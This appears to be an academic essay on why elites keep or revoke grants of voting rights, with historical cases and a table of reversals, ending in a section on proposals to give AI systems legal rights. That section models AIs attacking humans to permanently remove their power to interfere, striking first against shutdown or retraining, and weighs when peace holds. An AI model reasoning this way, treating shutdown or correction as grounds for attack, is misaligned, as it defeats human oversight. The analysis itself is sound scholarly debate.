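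These constitutions give appointed senators de jure power, whereas the elite in the 2008 model have to buy power again each year. They also give the elite some of the assurance that poor voters could not provide in the 2001 model. A general who expects a friendly Senate to block high taxes has less reason to return to power by force. Some democracies may therefore have lasted because the elite had captured them, and a fairer constitution might have led to a coup or prevented the transition to democracy.

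### Slaveholding families in Texas

Old elites can keep political office after they lose their legal privileges, as the slaveholding elite did in Texas after the Civil War. In *The Long Shadow of Slavery*, Bellani, Hager and Maurer (2020) found that men from slaveholding backgrounds made up more than half of nearly every Texas legislature until the late 1890s, although only about a quarter of the state's families had owned slaves in 1860. These legislators were more likely than their colleagues to be Democrats and to work in agriculture, and they more often came from counties with good cotton soil.

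This persistence is striking because emancipation had destroyed much of the families' wealth. *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Philipp Ager, Leah Boustan and Katherine Eriksson, 2021) compares white Southern households that had been equally rich in 1860. Those with more of their wealth in slaves had lost far more by 1870, but their sons had almost caught up by 1900. Marriage into other elite families appears to have helped, so breaking up estates might not have been enough to end the old elite's influence.

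A legislature full of former slaveholders is only indirect evidence of capture. Rich and educated men held most seats in many legislatures, including some that passed laws such men disliked. To show capture, we would also need to know that these men changed policy, and that voters would have chosen differently if free to do so. In Texas, the second condition is easier to accept for Black voters than for white farmers, many of whom shared their representatives' views.

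Descent from a conquistador is a poor predictor of how a Central American president will govern. Acemoglu and Robinson's working paper cites genealogical research that found 48 presidents among the descendants of one conquistador, Cristóbal de Alfaro. Of these, 25 governed Costa Rica, which Acemoglu and Robinson elsewhere present as a success because its land and education reforms helped democracy to last. The Somoza family, who ruled Nicaragua as dictators, came from the same line.

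### Measuring power apart from its results

The 2008 model's main weakness is that it can explain almost any outcome. If policy stays the same after democratization, the elite must have increased their spending on power, and if policy changes, something must have limited what they could do. Neither explanation can be tested without separate evidence of that spending. Such evidence is hard to find because bribes and threats leave few records, and a landlord whose tenants already know what he wants may not need to threaten anyone.

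Acemoglu and Robinson say in the 2006 version that their historical cases illustrate the model rather than test it. In one of the most vivid, from Colombia, a new left-wing party, the Unión Patriótica, won 14 seats in Congress in 1986. By 1988, according to Amnesty International figures that they cite, more than 500 of its members had been murdered, including four members of Congress. The killings were an exercise of de facto power, but they do not show whether democracy made the violence worse, as the model predicts, or whether the party's opponents would have used it under any regime.

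A study of village councils in the Indian state of Maharashtra, by Siwan Anderson, Patrick Francois and Ashok Kotwal, comes closer to a test because it measures a source of power directly. In his 2026 lectures, Acemoglu describes it as a possible case of captured democracy. Elections there are free, with little fraud or coercion, but landowners from the Maratha caste dominate many councils. Where they own more of the land, wages are lower, even though farms are more productive and more profitable. Landowners also often undermine programmes meant to help the poor. Many villagers believe elections work properly but say landowners hold the power. Anderson and colleagues attribute this to patron-client ties, in which poorer villagers depend on landowners and support them in return.

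Even this comparison is imperfect, because villages where Marathas own most of the land may differ in other ways that affect wages, such as how easily workers can travel to jobs in town. The Chilean evidence is more convincing because the land and the landlords stayed the same while the ballot changed.

Democracies can also disappoint for reasons other than elite capture. In the lectures, Acemoglu reports that democracies collect more tax than other regimes but have little or no effect on inequality. One possible reason is that the middle class controls elections and votes benefits to itself. Another is that democracy opens skilled jobs to people who were shut out of them, as it did in South Africa after apartheid, and so increases inequality within the group it freed. The higher taxes also count against strict invariance, because an elite that had fully offset the vote would have kept taxes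 down.

### Cases where the vote changed policy

Several studies have found that voting rights changed what governments did, even where rich landowners remained powerful. Naidu estimates that disenfranchising laws in the American South cut the number of teachers in Black schools, which implies that elites had not already cancelled the effect of Black votes. In *Do Black Politicians Matter?*, Trevon Logan (2020) estimates that during Reconstruction, when those votes counted most, each additional Black officeholder raised a county's tax revenue by 20 cents per person, more than an hour's wage at the time. The gap in literacy between Black and white residents also narrowed. The increase in taxes disappeared when Reconstruction ended and Black officeholders lost power.

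Brazil is a more recent example, in which no one's legal rights changed. People who could not read had regained the vote in 1985, but they still had to fill in a paper ballot, and about a quarter of ballots in legislative elections were blank or invalid. In 1998 the government introduced electronic voting machines in municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters. The machines showed candidates' photographs and guided voters through each step. Thomas Fujiwara (2015), in *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health*, compared municipalities just above and just below the cut-off. The machines raised the share of valid votes by about 12 percentage points, mostly among less educated voters.

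Fujiwara then compared states that adopted the machines at different speeds. Wider use of the machines shifted about 3.4 per cent of state budgets towards health care, and fewer mothers with little education had underweight babies. Brazil's incomes were among the most unequal in the world, so its elite had the means and the motive to resist. Perhaps they did not notice such a technical change, or perhaps public clinics threatened them less than land reform would have.

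Elites may therefore offset some uses of the vote much more than others. They have the strongest reason to defend income that depends on political control, such as profits from cheap farm labour. Voters may more easily win services that cost each rich taxpayer a little and threaten nobody's business. The 2008 model cannot show this because it contains only one policy, which the elite either control or do not.

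### What Acemoglu says now

Acemoglu's general account of politics now includes the idea that elites can offset the vote. Acemoglu (2025, *Nobel Lecture*) starts from two things that change slowly, a country's political institutions and its distribution of resources. These shape economic policy and the next period's political institutions through de jure and de facto power. A group that holds both kinds of power can use them to protect its position, though Acemoglu says this does not always happen.

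In a footnote to the lecture, he writes that a political system facing a threat of revolution may "further extend or contract the franchise". The footnote cites the 2008 model as a case in which landowners' investments in power help determine whether democracy survives. Unlike the 2000 model, the lecture treats the franchise as something political conflict can widen or narrow.

Acemoglu also defines institutions broadly, to include how officials interpret and enforce a law as well as the law itself. By that definition, Mississippi's political institutions changed with the violence of 1875, although the Fifteenth Amendment stayed the same. The definition makes it easier to describe what Black voters lost, but harder to test whether a legal right binds an elite, because when officials stop enforcing a right, the institution counts as having changed rather than failed.

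## How often grants are reversed, and why many last

The French law of 1850 and the Southern constitutions are well known because they took the vote from so many people, which makes them a poor guide to how often grants are reversed. To estimate that rate, we would need to count both the reversals and the years in which people held a vote they could have lost.

### Counting reversals

Nobody seems to have published a worldwide count of reversals. Przeworski (2009), in *Conquered or Granted?*, had the data to attempt one, covering suffrage rules around the world since the first representative institutions, but analysed only extensions. Przeworski says in a footnote that restrictions raise different theoretical questions and that he ignores them "for the lack of space". The article also leaves out the United States, where the states set their own voting rules, so even a full count from its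 data would miss the American South.

*The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) uses the same data and counts 47 extensions of the vote to poorer men in 1,371 country-years in which some men still lacked it, or about 3 per cent a year. It does not give a matching figure for losses.

*Suffrage and Voting Secrecy in General Elections* (Przeworski, 2010) records 108 countries that began with secret voting and 37 later moves to it. Governments withdrew secrecy 11 times, about once for every 13 times they introduced it, and it later returned each time. Secrecy is easier to restore than the vote because the people who want it back can still vote.

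Researchers could use newer datasets to count losses of voting rights, but each dataset would miss important cases. The Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy, available from Our World in Data, records whether a country has universal male suffrage, universal female suffrage and elections that are on track. It would not show Brazil's law of 1881, because Brazil already had an income test and so did not have universal suffrage before the law. V-Dem, a research project that rates democracies, estimates the share of adults with the legal right to vote. According to Our World in Data, this measure leaves out restrictions based on residence or criminal convictions, so the French law of 1850 might hardly count, since it worked mainly through a residence rule.

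Reversal has been fairly common, at least in the United States. Bateman's partial list of groups that lost the vote includes free Black men before the Civil War, Black Southerners after Reconstruction, many noncitizen immigrants in the early twentieth century, and people with felony convictions.

A count of reversals should also separate cases where one group loses the vote and everyone else keeps it, as in France in 1850, from cases where free elections end for everyone, as in Germany after 1933. Ending free elections can break the promise in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory too, if the rich do it to escape taxation. But the rich also lose their vote, so it does not show whether the newly enfranchised were easy to single out.

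*Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen 2014) lists France from 1852 to 1869 as a backlash against democracy, along with Italy, Austria, Germany, Spain and Portugal between the world wars. Four of these countries are among the 12 in the paper's Western European sample, so at least a third of that sample had a reversal between 1820 and 1938. But in most of these cases, a ruler ended elections or made them meaningless for everyone. The French backlash on the list begins just after Louis-Napoleon restored the vote to three million men.

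After the First World War, single groups probably lost the vote less often. Przeworski finds that 94 countries had at least universal male suffrage and a secret ballot in their first electoral rules, and all but three of them adopted those rules after the war. Political conflict then shifted from who could vote to whether anyone could oppose the government. SweDev's *V-Dem Democracy Report 2026* estimates that nearly three-quarters of the world's people live under autocratic rule, many of them in countries where almost every adult has the legal right to vote.

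### Evidence that threats produce grants

The evidence about why governments grant the vote is much better, and most of it supports Acemoglu and Robinson. Przeworski measured unrest by counting the strikes, demonstrations and riots in each country each year. Governments were more likely to extend the vote to the lower classes when unrest was high. Extensions to women followed a different pattern, which Przeworski attributes to competition between parties.

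This test is weakened by the possibility that strikes and reforms have a common cause, such as a split in the government. Aidt and Jensen's 2011 version of *Workers of the World, Unite!* makes this objection and proposes using revolutions abroad instead. News of a revolution in Paris, which a franchise debate in Copenhagen had not caused, could frighten the Danish king. In March 1848, he made hasty concessions to a crowd outside his palace as revolution spread across central Europe.

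For the 2014 version, Aidt and Jensen recorded 42 revolutionary events in Europe and based their main estimates on the 16 largest. In some estimates, they gave more weight to events in nearby countries or countries with a related language. They tested whether a country's franchise grew after revolutions elsewhere, controlling for the franchise's usual level in that country, changes common to all countries, income, schooling, urban growth and war.

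Each additional revolution abroad was associated with a rise of about 2 percentage points in the share of men who could vote, and raised the odds of a suffrage reform that year by 75 per cent. Revolutions had more effect on nearby countries and less effect where incomes were more unequal. The theory predicts the weaker effect in unequal countries, because a rich elite that expects heavy taxes under democracy has more reason to use repression.

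The main difficulty is that European revolutions came in waves, around 1820, 1830, 1848 and 1917 to 1919, when much else was changing too. A country's location and the year together account for 87 per cent of the variation in the distance-weighted measure of threat. When Aidt and Jensen allow for shocks that affected all countries in a given year, the effect remains about as large, but one version of the estimate is only weakly distinguishable from zero. The effect was smaller in a wider sample of 21 countries.

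War may explain some of the same reforms. Ingesson and colleagues found that countries with conscript armies were more likely to extend the vote to poorer men, but only during a war. This timing fits an exchange of votes for military service better than it fits governments' fear of their own soldiers, which would have been most justified just after a war, when armed men came home. Such an exchange does not guarantee that the vote will last. Irish Catholic smallholders, for example, gained the vote in 1793 and lost it in 1829.

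### Why this does not show that grants bind

Evidence about what causes elites to grant the vote cannot show whether those grants were believable promises. A study of extensions would find that revolutions led to reform even if every frightened elite took the vote back five years later, and it would find the same if none ever did.

In the model behind their test, Aidt and Jensen assume that extending the vote transfers power permanently. They also leave out transfers of money. They say this does not matter for their test, although the choice between money and votes is "vital" for explaining why the vote works as a commitment. When they later allow for welfare spending, they find that countries that spent more extended the vote somewhat less, as the theory predicts, but the difference is too small to distinguish from zero.

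One of their checks comes closer to testing durability. When they excluded extensions that governments wholly or partly reversed within ten years, the link between revolutions and reform became weaker but remained clear, so the theory does not depend on short-lived grants. We would expect a weaker link if some concessions made under the greatest threat were also the first to be reversed, but removing a few cases could also weaken it by chance.

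A direct test would follow each grant after the danger had passed and compare concessions made under threat with those made in calm times. It would also have to measure what voters could achieve with the vote. After the promises of 1848, Denmark adopted a broad franchise for its lower house and kept it. But a new constitution in 1866 gave the richest taxpayers much more weight in choosing the upper house. A dataset covering only the lower house would show no reversal.

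### Parties that need the new voters

Britain's Reform Act of 1832 is a standard example of a grant that lasted. No later government tried to repeal it. However, the Act closed some older and broader franchises to newcomers. In Preston, where nearly every man had been able to vote, existing voters could keep the vote, but others now had to occupy property worth £10 a year.

The Act's survival is weak evidence about promises to the poor, most of whom gained nothing from it. Aidt and Jensen suggest that small extensions of the vote could prevent a revolution by satisfying the middle-class men who might otherwise lead it. These men had money and newspapers as well as votes, so taking their votes away would have been dangerous. The Act also let the electorate grow without new laws, because a man could gain the vote by becoming richer.

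The reform of 1867 is a better test because it enfranchised many working men in the towns. Przeworski cites an estimate that the electorate grew from 4.8 per cent of the population in 1865 to 8.8 per cent in 1868. A Liberal government had proposed a narrower bill in 1866, and the Conservatives passed a wider one. Both parties then competed for the new voters, so a party that tried to remove them would have helped its opponent.

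*Democracy in Spanish America*, by Aguilar, Posada-Carbó and Zimmermann, argues that competition similarly encouraged parties in New Granada to widen the electorate before 1853, even though other Spanish American countries had already widened and narrowed theirs. But competition can also give a party a reason to disenfranchise people, as it did in France in 1850. Competition protects people best when more than one party hopes to win their votes, or when their own party cannot win without them. Black Southerners lost this protection once northern Republicans could win national elections without the South.

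In *How Suffrage Politics Made, And Makes, America*, Valelly uses the term "suffrage regime" for the laws and institutions that support a particular distribution of voting rights. Parties can build one to protect people's right to vote or to keep them from voting. The white primary and the poll tax made Southern disenfranchisement last in much the same way that party competition protected British workers' right to vote.

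Elites may also leave the vote in place because they like its results. Lizzeri and Persico argue that many in the British elite wanted a larger electorate because it would push politicians to spend money on public services instead of patronage. If so, there was no commitment problem, since the elite had no reason to reverse the grant.

Przeworski's *Political Rights, Property Rights, and Economic Development* presents a model in which a wider franchise speeds up growth by stopping the rich from exploiting everyone else. With illustrative numbers, annual growth is 1.1 per cent when 4 per cent of people can vote, roughly the share in Britain before 1832. It reaches 2.9 per cent when 73 per cent can vote and falls only to 2.7 per cent under universal suffrage. This suggests that the rich might gain less than they expected from ending universal suffrage, though the model does not show that a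 wider franchise makes them better off.

### Organized voters and outside protectors

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that newly enfranchised people protect the vote by organizing. Przeworski concludes that parties did organize the poorer classes once they could vote. A party that exists because of these voters has a stronger reason to defend them than one that merely finds them useful. European workers often had their own labour parties, whereas Black Southerners depended on a national party with many other supporters. This difference may help explain why thirty years of organized voting did not protect Black Southerners' right to vote.

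An outside government can protect voters who are too weak to protect themselves, as Congress did for Black Southerners in 1867. *Racial Restrictions on Voting* (Dharmapala, 2024) provides the widest evidence on this, covering 131 mostly English-speaking jurisdictions between 1730 and 2000. Racial bars spread in waves, first in the United States after independence and then in most regions late in the nineteenth century. They did not spread in the Caribbean in that later wave, where British colonies had abolished theirs around 1830 under pressure from London.

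Dharmapala compared colonies that became independent under settler control with jurisdictions that never came under such control. Ten years after independence, the probability of a racial bar on voting in the settler-controlled colonies was about 60 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. Leaving out jurisdictions that were already independent when they entered the data makes the estimate smaller, but it is still clear. Dharmapala argues that local settlers had less influence over a distant government, though that government was not necessarily more egalitarian.

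This protection often ends when the outsider leaves or loses interest, but women's suffrage is an exception. Teele (2020), in *Women & the Vote*, finds that a conqueror or colonial power imposed it in 28 per cent of the countries that adopted it. Every new constitution since 1950 that gave men the vote has given it to women on the same terms. Most newly independent countries therefore kept equal voting for women without a foreign power to enforce it.

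### When citizens defend each other

Even without an outside protector, a government may keep its promises if citizens would resist together whenever it broke one. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast modelled this with a ruler and two groups of citizens. The ruler can violate the rights of either group, and falls from power only if both resist. Each group wants its own rights to be safe, but it loses something by resisting on behalf of the other, and the ruler can offer it a share of the gains from the violation if it doesn't resist.

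Suppose, using invented numbers, that keeping the vote is worth 20T to each group and that joining the resistance costs 2T. If one group loses its vote, the other should help if staying quiet would leave it with more than a 10 per cent chance of losing its own vote next. If the ruler also offers it 4T to stay quiet, it should help only if that chance is above 30 per cent.

Resistance is easier when both groups agree on what counts as a violation, and a constitution that states plainly who may vote can help them agree. But citizens still have to believe that an attack on someone else's vote endangers their own.

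White Southerners had little reason to believe this when a law seemed likely to exclude only Black men. Immigrants in Maryland did fear losing their own votes, but that fear cannot explain why voters there also rejected an amendment aimed only at men who were not white. Some voters may have thought that amendment unjust.

### New majorities that exclude others

Extending the vote to one group can make another group's vote less secure. Bateman finds that free Black men in the United States lost the vote in the early nineteenth century as state legislatures and constitutional conventions restricted Black voters and removed property and tax requirements for white men. The politicians who most wanted to extend the vote to poor white men were also the most determined to take it from Black men.

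New York's constitution of 1777 had no racial test for voting. In 1821, a convention dropped the property requirement for most white men but required Black men to own $250 of property. North Carolina in 1835 and Pennsylvania in 1838 limited the vote to white men.

Bateman argues that political leaders chose to define "the people" as the white men whose support they wanted, and that different leaders could have chosen otherwise. He therefore rejects the idea that democracy for white men made racial bars on voting inevitable. Dharmapala also finds no evidence, across many jurisdictions, that abolishing property tests caused racial bars. The two findings are compatible, because American politicians could have combined the two changes for their own purposes even if politicians elsewhere usually did not.

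Free Black men were too few in most states to stop such a change. If a threatened group is 10 per cent of the electorate and all its members vote against exclusion, the measure needs just over 55 per cent of the other voters to pass. If the group is 40 per cent, the measure needs about 83 per cent of the others. A group that is half the electorate can block the measure alone if officials count the votes honestly, which they did not do in much of the South.

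Before the Civil War, extending the vote to more white men made some people who could already vote more likely to lose that right. The old property requirement was unfair, but it did not distinguish by race.

### Women's suffrage

Women's suffrage has lasted unusually well, and it owes little to fear of revolution. Teele finds that most commonly, in about 44 per cent of countries, some men gained the vote first and women later. In those countries, parties tended to support women's suffrage when they faced close elections and expected to win women's votes. Women's movements helped by putting the issue on the agenda and showing parties that women would vote. In 32 countries for which Teele has information, the leaders in office at the time of reform were almost evenly divided among left, centre and right.

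Bateman finds that American women lost the vote only twice, in New Jersey in 1807 and in Utah in 1887. New Jersey's constitution of 1776 gave the vote to all inhabitants with £50 of property. Few married women could qualify, because their property generally belonged to their husbands. In 1807 the legislature limited the vote to white men, and the same law eased the property rule for men who paid tax. Utah's territorial legislature gave women the vote in 1870, and Congress took it away as part of a campaign against Mormon polygamy.

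Both reversals happened where women had little electoral power over the people making the decision. Women were a small minority of New Jersey's voters, and Congress made the decision for Utah. Once women are half the electorate, a party that wants to remove them has to win almost every man's vote or stop relying on voters. Women also live in every district and belong to every class, so a party cannot easily exclude them without angering its own supporters. This gives them more protection than racial minorities or migrant workers have, even if women have no party of their own.

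### The cases compared

In the table below, only Prussia's king took back a vote he himself had granted. Usually a later government or a different authority withdrew it. The typical grant lasted just over 30 years, and people typically waited more than 50 years to get the vote back. In 11 of the 14 cases the wait was at least 38 years, so many of the adults who lost the vote probably never voted again. These figures cover only grants that were later withdrawn. The table gives ranges for the American South because states there rewrote their rules at different times, from 1890 to 1908.

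| Voters | Who granted | Who revoked | Method | Years lasted | Years until restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey women | Revolutionary state congress | State legislature | Sex and race bar | 31 | 113 |
| New York Black men | Revolutionary state convention | State convention | Property test for Black men | 44 | 49 |
| French men, 1792 | Revolutionary assembly | Later assembly | Tax test | 3 | 53 |
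| Irish Catholic smallholders | Irish Parliament | UK Parliament | Higher property test | 36 | 55 |
| Brazilian men | Emperor | Parliament | Literacy and proof of income | 57 | 104 |
| French men, 1848 | Republican government | Conservative assembly | Residence test | 2 | 1.5 |
| Prussian men | King | Same king | Votes weighted by tax | 1 | 69 |
| Colombian men | Congress | Conservative-led coalition | Literacy or property test | 33 | 50 |
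| Cape Black men | British Crown | White-controlled Parliament | Separate roll | 83 | 58 |
| Cape Coloured men | British Crown | White-controlled Parliament | Separate roll | 103 | 38 |
| Peruvian men | Congress | Later Congress | Literacy test | 35 | 84 |
| Southern Black men | US Congress | Southern Democrats | Force, fraud and voting tests | 23–41 | 57–75 |
| Spanish men | Revolutionary government | Restored monarchy | Tax test | 10 | 12 |
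| Utah women | Territorial legislature | US Congress | Repeal | 17 | 9 |

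## Would humans keep a grant of rights to AI systems? The arguments since 2024

AI systems have no legal rights today. Companies own them and may copy, retrain or delete them at will. Since 2024 several writers have proposed giving advanced AI systems rights, partly to make conflict with humans less likely. Humans would then face the same commitment problem as the elite, because the rights would give an AI system a reason to keep the peace only if it expected humans to honor them.

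*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal. Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, circulated a draft in 2024, and the Virginia Law Review published the article in June 2026. They would give AI systems private law rights, meaning the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Their case depends only on how AI systems respond to incentives, not on whether they are conscious.

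The proposal is meant for AI systems that are roughly as capable as people, can plan, and have goals that partly conflict with those of their owners. Humans can switch off much weaker systems, and much stronger ones could easily overpower humanity, so Salib and Goldstein expect rights to make little difference in either case.

### The game without rights

The model has two players, "humans" and "AIs". Each can attack the other or leave it alone. For humans, an attack means shutting the AIs down, retraining them or controlling them completely. For AIs, it means permanently taking away humans' power to interfere. Salib and Goldstein assign these payoffs:

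| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans and AIs each do better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Attacking a peaceful opponent gives a payoff of 5,000 instead of 3,000, and attacking an opponent who also attacks gives 1,000 instead of 0. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, though they would have got 3,000 each if both had stayed peaceful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Legal penalties cannot deter the AIs, because they already expect humans to shut them down.

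### Why a right not to be shut down fails

Suppose humans promise not to delete AIs or change their goals, but still make them work for human ends. In Salib and Goldstein's example, the promise transfers 1,500 of the humans' 5,000 to the AIs. If the AIs trust the promise, they obey, because 1,500 is more than the 1,000 they would get by fighting. Humans keep exploiting them, because the remaining 3,500 is more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone.

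This peace is fragile. The AIs need more than 1,000 and the humans more than 3,000, so peace is possible only if a one-sided attack is worth more than 4,000. Salib and Goldstein show that at 3,999 no division of the gains gives each side what it needs, although the two sides still face a prisoner's dilemma.

The promise is also hard to believe. Humans lose whatever the AIs gain from it, so humans would benefit from breaking it later. AIs that foresee this will attack first. The problem gets worse if humans expect AIs to grow stronger, because humans then have a reason to attack while they can still win.

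### Why trade might hold

Trade benefits both sides. A human who owns computers might offer an AI system computing time in exchange for a vaccine design. Without enforceable contracts, each party would do best by taking the other's goods and giving nothing, so nobody trades and each side gets a payoff of 1. If a court makes defaulters pay, both sides honour the bargain and each gets 3. Property rights let AIs keep what they earn, and the right to sue discourages humans from demanding better terms by threatening to destroy the AIs.

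No court could enforce a treaty in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other, because the destroyed party could not sue. But courts can enforce small contracts, which the two sides can make repeatedly. If each round of trade has a payoff of 3 and a successful attack has a payoff of 5,000, trade is worth more after 1,667 rounds. Salib and Goldstein argue that humans would then keep the grant of rights, because they would lose more in trade by breaking it than they could seize.

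This proposal differs from the promise in Acemoglu and Robinson's 2000 model, where the elite give the poor the power to set taxes. Humans would give up no power to make law, and the AIs would rely entirely on humans continuing to find the arrangement profitable.

Trade must also remain useful to AIs that can do everything better than people. Salib and Goldstein argue that it can, because of comparative advantage, the principle that you can gain by hiring someone less skilled than you if your own time is worth more elsewhere. An AI system short of computer chips might pay humans to maintain its servers and save the chips for work it values more. The argument fails if the scarce resource is one that humans need to live, such as energy, because the AI system would then gain more by taking the energy and letting the humans die.

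### Testing the 1,667 rounds

The figure of 1,667 depends on an unusual rule in the model. A player who attacks gets 5,000 in total, even after earning thousands from trade, so the prospect of losing past profits discourages an attack. If attackers could keep what they had already earned, only future trade would matter, and each side would always need to expect at least 1,667 more rounds to have a reason not to attack. Salib and Goldstein assume that trade has no fixed end, so this change alone does not defeat their argument.

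Discounting is a bigger difficulty. The 1,667 rounds count a gain in the distant future as fully equal to one today. In footnote 234, Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would in general "simply mean more iterations were required". That is true only for very patient players. If d is the discount factor per round, trading for ever is worth

3 / (1 − d).

This reaches 5,000 only when d is at least 0.9994. At 0.9995, trade overtakes an attack after 3,583 rounds, as the footnote suggests. At 0.999, trading for ever is worth only 3,000, so trade never overtakes an attack.

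The risk of revocation has the same effect. If players do not discount, but in each round there is a 0.06 per cent chance that humans withdraw the rights for good, the expected value of trade is 3 divided by 0.0006, or 5,000, and peace is no longer worth more than a successful attack. The two effects add up, so if d is 0.9997, the revocation rate has to stay below about 0.03 per cent.

Salib and Goldstein could reply that their numbers are only illustrative and that rounds may be very short, because AI systems could make billions of contracts. The table uses the same yearly discount factor of 0.95 as the earlier examples and keeps the gain at 3 per round.

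| Length of one round | Value of trading for ever |
|---|---|
| One hour | about 512,000 |
| One day | about 21,300 |
| One week | about 3,040 |
| One year | 60 |

The argument holds easily with daily rounds but fails with weekly ones. Shorter rounds help only because they add more trade to each year. Whatever the length of a round, trade must bring each side at least 250 a year, or 5 per cent of what a successful attack would yield. If there is also a 5 per cent chance each year that humans withdraw the rights, the minimum rises to about 490. Nobody knows whether trade between humans and AI systems would be that valuable compared with what either could seize.

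Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to grow enormously, which would make the target easier to reach. But the AIs' savings would grow too, which would increase the temptation to confiscate them. The model keeps the reward for an attack at 5,000 however rich the two sides become.

Peace is not secure if trade is worth only slightly more than an attack. Each side still prefers to attack if it expects the other to, and Salib and Goldstein accept that both might do so. If trade is worth 6,000, an AI system should keep the peace unless it thinks humans are more likely than not to attack. If trade is worth only 5,100, a 10 per cent chance of a human attack is enough to make it strike first. A modest risk of revocation could therefore lead to war by lowering the value of trade, even if that value stayed above 5,000.

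The same calculation applies to humans. Suppose each round carries a 0.06 per cent chance that AIs become strong enough to destroy humanity at no risk to themselves. Humans' expected gains from trade then also fall to 5,000, which gives them a reason to attack now. Salib and Goldstein say that rights which benefit both sides avoid this problem, but that is true only if the risk is small. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private, partly because a sudden growth in AI power would weaken humans' reasons to respect the other rights.

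### Repeal, taxes and divided humans

Some readers have objected that private law rights would be as easy to repeal as any others. This is legally correct, since a legislature could repeal an AI property statute with the same vote it would need to repeal a ban on deleting AI systems. Salib and Goldstein argue that humans would not want to repeal private law rights, because doing so would end their trade with AI systems. This gives those rights an advantage over a bare right not to be shut down, which humans can violate without losing any contracts.

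Still, in the model humans can only honour the contracts or end them, whereas a legislature can also tax. Each side gets 1 unit per round without trade, so the AIs would keep trading for anything more. Suppose humans tax away 1.9 of the AIs' 3 units in each round. The AIs would still trade for the remaining 1.1, and humans would get 4.9, up from 3. But the AIs would now need 4,546 rounds instead of 1,667 before trading was worth more to them than attacking. In the terms used for the vote, the tax lowers T without withdrawing the right. Humans gain from such a tax until the AIs stop trading or start fighting.

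Treating humanity as one player hides another danger, because the people who profit from trade may not be the people who profit from confiscation. Salib and Goldstein give the example of early modern Portugal in a footnote. The Portuguese Inquisition targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent, took all their assets and used the money to find more victims. Foreign merchants grew reluctant to deal with the Portuguese, and the country as a whole suffered heavy losses. But the Inquisition kept the proceeds, and the king and nobles could do little to stop it.

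### California's Alien Land Laws

Salib and Goldstein admit that without political rights, AIs' contract and property rights "might not be secure", because a government could tax away their value. They answer that foreign corporations and noncitizen immigrants already live with this risk. Many cannot vote, yet few governments tax them that heavily, because that would destroy the benefits of dealing with them. Salib and Goldstein make no firm prediction about whether AI systems should have political rights.

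The history of Japanese farmers in California makes this answer less reassuring. In 1913 the state barred "aliens ineligible to citizenship" from buying farmland or leasing it for more than three years. Federal law at the time let only white immigrants and those of African birth or descent become citizens, so the act affected Japanese farmers most without naming them. In 1920 Californians voted by about three to one for a stricter law that also banned farmland leases and tried to stop Japanese parents from managing land held in the names of their American-born children. The US Supreme Court upheld the main restrictions in 1923, and the law stood until California's supreme court struck it down in 1952.

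Japanese farmers grew a large share of California's vegetables and berries and paid rent to white landowners, but this trade did not protect the farmers' rights. Most of the landowners and shoppers who benefited from it did not campaign for the laws restricting those rights. The campaigners included competing farmers, labour unions and politicians looking for votes.

Some of the details favour Salib and Goldstein. The 1913 act let Japanese owners keep the land they already had, and many families got around it by buying through their children or through companies. The state did more to restrict what Japanese immigrants could acquire than to confiscate what they owned. It also left alone their houses and shops, which a treaty between the United States and Japan protected. President Woodrow Wilson, worried about relations with Japan, sent his secretary of state to Sacramento to argue against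 the 1913 bill.

But AI systems would have no foreign government to speak for them and no path to citizenship. California took the right to buy farms only from foreigners who could never become citizens, and so could never vote. A German or Italian immigrant who had not yet become a citizen could still buy one. Racial prejudice lay behind both the bar on citizenship and the bar on buying farms, so the case cannot show that the prospect of a vote protected the Europeans. It does show that a democracy can take valuable property rights from a permanently voteless group while trade with that group is flourishing. Foreign corporations are an even weaker comparison, because they have human shareholders and can often take their business elsewhere.

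### Revocation after an attack

Salib and Goldstein also consider the fear that humans could not take the rights back if the experiment went wrong. They reply that if some AIs tried to overpower humanity and failed, people would probably unite against sharing the world with AIs, and the rights "would not likely stand in the way". They add that overriding AI rights would raise fewer moral problems than overriding human rights, because humans would have granted AI rights for the sake of safety.

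This reassures humans but weakens the promise to AIs. A threat to punish only the attackers would strengthen the peace, since an AI system could keep its rights by behaving well. But the reaction Salib and Goldstein describe would affect all AIs, including those that had honoured every contract. Their model cannot represent the distinction between attackers and other AIs because it treats all AIs as one player.

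Suppose there are 1,000 independent AI systems, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attempting an attack in a given year. Every system then faces a revocation risk of about 9.5 per cent a year, almost all of it from attacks by other systems. With a discount factor of 0.95, that risk cuts the value of the grant by almost two-thirds. An AI system that expected another to attack would have less reason not to join in, since it would lose its rights either way.

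Salib and Goldstein offer a better approach elsewhere in the article. Once AIs own property, courts can fine the system that breaks a rule or bar it from certain kinds of business. These penalties would leave the promise to the other systems intact, but only if voters accepted them after a frightening attack.

### Would other owners be afraid?

Another argument for property rights relies on owners' fear of expropriation and does not require humans and AIs to trade. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi asks why the other 49 American states do not expropriate Alaska, which has roughly a trillion dollars of wealth outside federal property. They have enough votes to amend the Constitution and could win a war. He argues that they refrain mainly because every other owner would worry that "he may be next", and people would stop working and investing.

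Assadi uses this argument to explain why AIs with property would not seize what humans own, even if human labour had become worthless. The argument would reassure AIs about humans only if humans who seized AI property would then fear for their own, and it is not obvious that they would. The line between humans and AI systems is easy to draw, unlike the line between Alaskans and other Americans, and no human owner expects to end up on the AI side of it. Weingast's model of citizens defending each other has the same weakness.

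Human owners would have more to fear from the confiscation of AI property if it were mixed with their own. If AI systems held ordinary shares and bonds, confiscating those assets could unsettle markets in which millions of people have invested their pensions. A special class of AI accounts would be much easier to seize without alarming anyone else.

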